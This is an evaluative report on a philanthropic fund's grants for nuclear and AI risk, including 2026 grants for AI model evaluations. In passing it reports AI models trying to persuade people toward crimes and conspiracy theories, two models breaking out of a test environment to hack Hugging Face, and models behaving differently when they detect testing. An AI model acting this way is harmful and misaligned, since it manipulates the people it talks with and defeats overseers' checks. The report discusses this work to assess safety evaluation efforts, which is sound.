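| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Technical expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government |
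| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |

Roughly $990,000 of this went to work involving AI and $690,000 to nuclear work. The fund paid for biosecurity work only when it also involved AI, even though Ruhl had written a guide to the subject.

Most of the diplomacy grants follow directly from the researchers' argument that talks between rivals can reduce several dangers at once. The grant to the Center for a New American Security instead funds a forum for the United States and its partners in Asia. Founders Pledge argues, correctly, that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the equipment and manufacturing needed for advanced AI chips, so any effective system of AI governance will need their cooperation. But export controls are on the agenda, and Beijing could easily see the forum as a way to coordinate against China.

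The $400,000 grant for research on ending a nuclear war was the year's largest. Founders Pledge made it in May, according to its *Impact Summary* (2026). Jeffrey Lewis leads the work at the James Martin Center, and Kori Schake leads it at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They are studying how adversaries could negotiate peace after nuclear weapons had killed civilians, and the grant also pays for advocacy to get the ideas to policymakers.

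Staff and Lewis developed the proposal from Ruhl's research on right of boom. Ruhl's figures suggest that donors were spending no more than about $1.1 million a year on such work, so a $400,000 grant is large for the field. The grant also follows his advice to include conservative institutions.

Ruhl identified the gap in his research, his colleagues helped design the project to fill it, and the fund he led paid for it. This is a weakness because people who have argued for an idea for years are not well placed to notice when a particular version of it is poor. The trustees' approval rules provide some check, but an outside review of the proposal would have been a better one.

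### A consortium with other people's money

In April 2025 Founders Pledge joined three other funders and an anonymous donor in setting up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its main organiser is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. The funders started with up to $10.2 million, of which the Corporation promised up to $4 million, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). They planned to distribute the money over two years, as Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported.

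Unlike the GCR Fund, the consortium invites applications. It received nearly 500 in its first round and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. Founders Pledge describes itself as a co-founder and presents the result as proof that funders can do more together, but it supplied less than 1% of the money. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists it as a supporter of only one project, a $440,000 award to Inter Mediate, a group that runs backchannel talks. Carnegie paid $400,000 of that, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), and the remaining $40,000 matches the grant in the GCR Fund's own accounts.

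Founders Pledge may have helped in other ways, such as by contributing ideas or assessing applications. The first round also included $650,000 from Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy and others for New America, a think tank, to study how to halt escalation after the first use of a nuclear weapon. This is good news for anyone who agrees with Ruhl about right of boom, but it also means the field is less neglected than when he wrote his guide, so the fund's next grant there will probably matter less.

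The consortium received over $68 million in promising proposals, more than twelve times what it awarded, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

### Money arriving faster than it leaves

The GCR Fund's balance was growing, and it had $7.46 million available on 3 December 2025. The 2024 figures below come from subtracting the other two years' figures from the fund's all-time totals, so they include any money the fund received or paid out in late 2022.

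| Year | Donations received | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.53 million | $0.32 million |
| 2024 | $2.14 million | $1.57 million |
| 2025 | $8.25 million | $1.68 million |
| All time | $10.93 million | $3.57 million |

In 2025 the fund granted about a fifth of what it received. At that rate of spending, the December balance would last almost four and a half years. This looks bad for a fund that Founders Pledge advertises as spending money now, when there is a separate Patient Philanthropy Fund for donors who want to wait. Goldberg has also criticised other providers for leaving charitable money unspent.

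Founders Pledge replies that donations were strong late in the year and that it would spend the vast majority of the balance "in the coming quarters". The accounts support the first claim. The fund began 2025 with less than $0.8 million and granted more than twice that during the year. Staff could not have spent the late donations earlier in the year, and rushing them out in December would probably have led to worse grants.

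The second part of the reply is harder to accept so far. In the first half of 2026 the fund put roughly $960,000 of its own money into five AI projects, and in October it made three grants on nuclear risks worth $250,000. Together these come to about $1.2 million, or a sixth of the December balance. This is a minimum, since there may be other grants. But to spend most of the balance within a year, the fund would have needed to grant several times as much, even without new donations.

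Keeping some money in reserve is sensible because a crisis could create a sudden need. One or two million dollars would cover several grants of the fund's usual size. A much larger reserve is hard to justify when the consortium had so many promising proposals it could not afford, unless staff think most of them were poor.

In its 2024 web report, Founders Pledge states that the fund received $5.1 million and paid out $2.1 million to 12 organisations and projects. Neither figure matches the 2024 row in the table or the fund's totals up to the end of 2024, which were about $2.7 million received and $1.9 million paid out.

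Founders Pledge doesn't explain the figures. Staff may have counted everything from the fund's launch until they wrote the report in 2025. That would require another $2.4 million in donations and $200,000 in grants in early 2025, which is plausible. Or they may have included money that members gave alongside the fund, as they did with Global Shield. A donor comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that donations rose by only 60% in 2025, when they nearly quadrupled.

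### Independence from the largest funders

Founders Pledge tells donors that the fund can act where the biggest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular groups, and it calls its own independence "a strategic asset". On the same page, it says it works on biosecurity with partners, "particularly Coefficient Giving", one of the largest funders in the field.

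Founders Pledge pays the fund's management costs and has received general support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so some of that support may help to pay the people who choose the grants. Ruhl moved to Coefficient's biosecurity team, which is the Coefficient team that Founders Pledge works with most closely.

None of this means that Coefficient Giving chooses the fund's grants, and some of those grants support the claim that the fund is independent. Three of the ten grants in 2025, worth $590,000, paid for work with conservative institutions or for talks designed to appeal to the Trump administration. A funder that Republicans distrust might have found these harder to arrange.

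Global Shield is another good example, which the fund supported at the start and for which Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2.32 million. A small funder can be useful by getting money to a new group before a large one is ready. The shared support also shows that the two funders like similar projects, so a donor who disagrees with Coefficient Giving's view of catastrophic risk won't get a very different one from the fund. Founders Pledge doesn't name a project that the fund supported after Coefficient turned it down for political reasons, which would be the most convincing evidence that the fund supports work Coefficient won't.

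Donors have little outside analysis to help them decide whether to give to the fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give effectively, used to recommend it because Founders Pledge ran it. Giving What We Can explains in *Founders Pledge* that it dropped the fund when it limited its recommendations to those made by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. It doesn't evaluate individual charities, so neither the earlier recommendation nor its removal shows whether the grants were good. It still accepts donations to the fund through its website.

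## How the fund chose its AI grants in 2026

In 2025 the GCR Fund focused mainly on talks between rival states. In the first half of 2026 it shifted its focus to the agencies that test AI models. Sammy Martin explained the new grants in Founders Pledge's review of those months. He argues that governments now accept the need to test the most advanced models, but have given the job to small teams that lack the means to do it well.

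The EU's AI Office was about to gain legal power over the companies that build these models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, but only if the companies agree. In June President Trump ordered the government to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Martin writes that without better tests, such mandates "produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance".

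He calls this a gap in capacity. He also sees a gap in durability, because politicians can dismantle a testing institute and the many groups working on AI policy often duplicate each other's efforts. The fund made three grants to address capacity and two to address durability.

| Recipient | Total | From the fund | From members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | Tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office |
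| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Metrics on manipulation for the same office |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | $63,000 | – | A public dashboard of test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | $100,000 | – | Polling and press work in Britain |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | $301,600 | – | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| **Total** | **$1,164,600** | **$964,600** | **$200,000** | |

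The fund's own list, on Founders Pledge's website, puts the grant to Future Matters at $295,960. Future Matters is based in Berlin, so the difference probably comes from currency conversion.

### Will a model try to manipulate people?

About 60% of the money went to work on manipulation. Martin's case for the largest grant draws on *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation published by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that Barnes had recommended in 2024. The evaluation measures whether a model tries to change people's minds, whereas most studies of AI persuasion measure whether it succeeds. Measuring attempts is useful because researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk a real person into terrorism, and because an argument that fails with one person may work on another.

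Each test was a conversation between two AI models. One had instructions to argue for a claim, and the other played a person who thought the claim was probably false. Another model then judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The researchers used 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories, which ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for serious crimes. They tested twelve models from five companies.

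Every model argued for the harmless claims. In the worst category, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade about 30% of the time, while a few models almost always refused. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 topics in this category, yet it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. OpenAI had apparently trained the model not to help with a crime, but had done much less to stop it from encouraging someone to commit one.

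GPT-4o also served as the judge, including in tests of itself, which could have distorted the results. The researchers therefore tried five judges and two simulated listeners, and GPT-4o's rate in the worst category stayed between 56% and 74%. Three people also labelled a sample of messages, and the original judge agreed with the majority of them 84% of the time. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs*, Begmuratov (2026) repeated part of the work on four open-weight models and found that they argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

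The evaluation does seem to measure what it is meant to, which is whether a model obeys someone who asks it to manipulate others. Martin is more concerned that future systems that people rely on for important decisions might manipulate them without being asked to. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that covert manipulation would need different tests.

FAR.AI shared its findings with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for extreme claims less often than earlier versions, by more than 50 percentage points. Martin cites this drop as evidence of what FAR.AI can achieve.

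Martin does not mention that in February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none. Founders Pledge published his review several months after that paper, but a donor reading the review would think that Google had fixed the problem.

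The omission makes FAR.AI's past work look more successful than it was, but the full story is a better argument for the grant because a voluntary fix didn't carry over to the next generation of models. Martin also writes that Google is the only major lab that formally tracks manipulation in its published safety framework, so tracking the risk didn't prevent the problem from returning. A regulator that repeated the test for each new model and could demand changes might do better.

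### What the AI Office could do with the tests

FAR.AI is building its new evaluations for a consortium that helps the AI Office with the risk of manipulation. Apart Research, another AI safety nonprofit, is running a six-month task force on the same risk. Martin says both grants were urgent because the office needed the results before its enforcement powers began in August.

The EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can order a company to take a model off the market, according to Gao's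 *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Outside testers have a formal role because the office can commission independent evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Martin was also right that the office is small. The unit using the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

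But the office itself ran some of the tests of AI hacking in a joint exercise with other governments, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

The August deadline is a weaker reason for the grants than Martin suggests. The fund's list dates both grants to June, at most nine weeks before the powers began, which is very little time to hire people, design an evaluation and check that it works. The office's first formal step, on 24 August, was to send companies requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Founders Pledge has not reported whether the office received or used the grantees' evaluations. But the deadline marked the start of enforcement, so tests that arrived in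 October could still be useful.

### How much other money there was

The AI Office was already offering outside organisations contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It allocated €1.2 million to work on manipulation, compared with €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*.

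FAR.AI won a share of this money. It leads the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and is a subcontractor on manipulation, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Founders Pledge's two grants on manipulation total roughly half the value of the EU's manipulation contract. Martin doesn't explain why the contract was too small or what the grants pay for that the EU doesn't already fund.

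FAR.AI announced in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had just raised over $30 million. But in the same newsletter it asked for up to $4 million more a year for areas that its existing donors didn't cover, including persuasion. This supports Martin's view that the work needed a new donor, though it is weaker evidence because it comes from the group asking for the money. FAR.AI could also presumably have spent some of its unrestricted funds on persuasion if it thought the work important enough.

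These two grants may also involve a conflict of interest. Members supplied $200,000 for them, and AI founders now account for a large share of Founders Pledge's pledges. Founders Pledge doesn't name the members who contributed, but it should, because the tests may help a regulator judge those donors' companies or their competitors.

### A common format for results

The grant to the EvalEval Coalition addresses a reporting problem. The same model can get different scores on the same test under different conditions, and testers don't record the conditions they used. In FAR.AI's follow-up, for example, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of the worst cases at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high setting. Publishing either number without the setting could make the model look much more dangerous, or much safer, than a rival.

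Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition, which has 400 members and has designed a standard format for results. The fund is paying for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where policymakers and researchers can compare results. Martin writes that CAISI has adopted the format, but doesn't say whether CAISI uses it for its own tests or just recommends it to others. This matters because the format will only help regulators if the people with the most important results use it. Still, the grant is $63,000, so it doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile.

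### Defending the institutions

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that advises officials on AI and biosecurity. Its grant pays for opinion polls and press work to defend the country's AI safety institutions, especially the AI Security Institute. Martin writes that political support for these institutions "has weakened under the current government", but gives no evidence.

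Later events make the claim harder to accept. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. Nothing in the speech suggests that the government was preparing to dismantle its safety work, though a speech doesn't guarantee the institute's budget, and support may have been weaker when Martin was writing.

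Martin's own argument also makes the danger seem smaller. He writes that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics", and cites Trump's order as proof. If he is right, a British government that closed its institute would soon need another. The better case for the grant is that rebuilding a team of specialists would take years, and $100,000 is a small price for reducing the chance of having to do so.

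Future Matters runs standing groups through which about 130 organisations share information and plan joint responses on AI policy and biosecurity. Martin's example of the problem they address is the release of Claude Mythos, when dozens of organisations each had to work out what had happened and what to say about it. They duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public. Future Matters took over two of its groups from other organisations that couldn't keep them going, which suggests that the groups are needed.

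Coordination may also make the 130 organisations slower to notice when a message they agreed on beforehand is wrong. The Hugging Face attack came in the month that the fund's list gives for this grant, so it would be a good early case to study. Founders Pledge has not reported whether the groups responded to it better than they had to Mythos.

### Was manipulation the right risk to fund?

Martin opens his review with Claude Mythos's hacking abilities and predicts that other models will soon help people make catastrophic bioweapons. Yet most of the money went to work on manipulation, which looks less likely to kill hundreds of millions of people. The AI Office also set aside less money for manipulation than for either of the other two risks.

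The EU's smaller budget for manipulation is also an argument for the grants. The $700,000 adds about 50% to the EU's contract on manipulation, but would have added only about 30% to its contract on cyberattacks. If extra money becomes less useful in proportion to what a field already has, cyberattack testing would need to be about one and a half times as important to be the better choice. Many specialists would probably say it is at least that important. But the American government now tests models for hacking too, so the funding gap is wider than the EU contracts suggest.

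Better tests may also become less informative, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden manipulation. It matters less for FAR.AI's existing test, in which Gemini 3 Pro still behaved badly.

Another worry is that donors are paying for something governments should buy themselves. The European Commission can raise its own budget, and its *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that EU law already requires the companies with the most advanced models to assess those models' risks. If charities fill every gap, officials have less reason to ask for money. A one-off grant while the Commission expands its staff is fairly easy to defend, but it would be a bad sign if the fund were still paying for the same work in 2028.

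An outside review of AI safety work suggests a different mix of grants. Michael Dickens, who wrote it for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concluded that technical research was much better funded than efforts to get governments to act on AI safety. The report's summary estimates that such efforts receive less than 10% as much money as research, and recommends polling and work with newsrooms. The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience closely matches that recommendation, but it made up only about 9% of the money from the fund and members, while the three evaluation grants made up about 66%.

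Dickens's survey is not a neutral ranking of advocacy and technical research. He decided early on to study advocacy, had no background in policy, and favours a moratorium on frontier AI. He also identifies a shortage of people who can turn technical ideas into enforceable standards, and FAR.AI and Apart are doing something close to that. Even so, the survey gives the fund a reason to spend more on advocacy than it did.

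Martin promised later posts on longer-term strategy, including how advanced AI could help solve the problems it creates. Only one of the three grants that Founders Pledge lists for October 2026 concerns AI. It gives $100,000 to the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, which the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab runs with the UN's disarmament research institute. The money pays for annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and simulated crises, and the organisers will pass their recommendations to the UN. This grant fits the researchers' original concern with great power rivalry better than any of the five Martin described.
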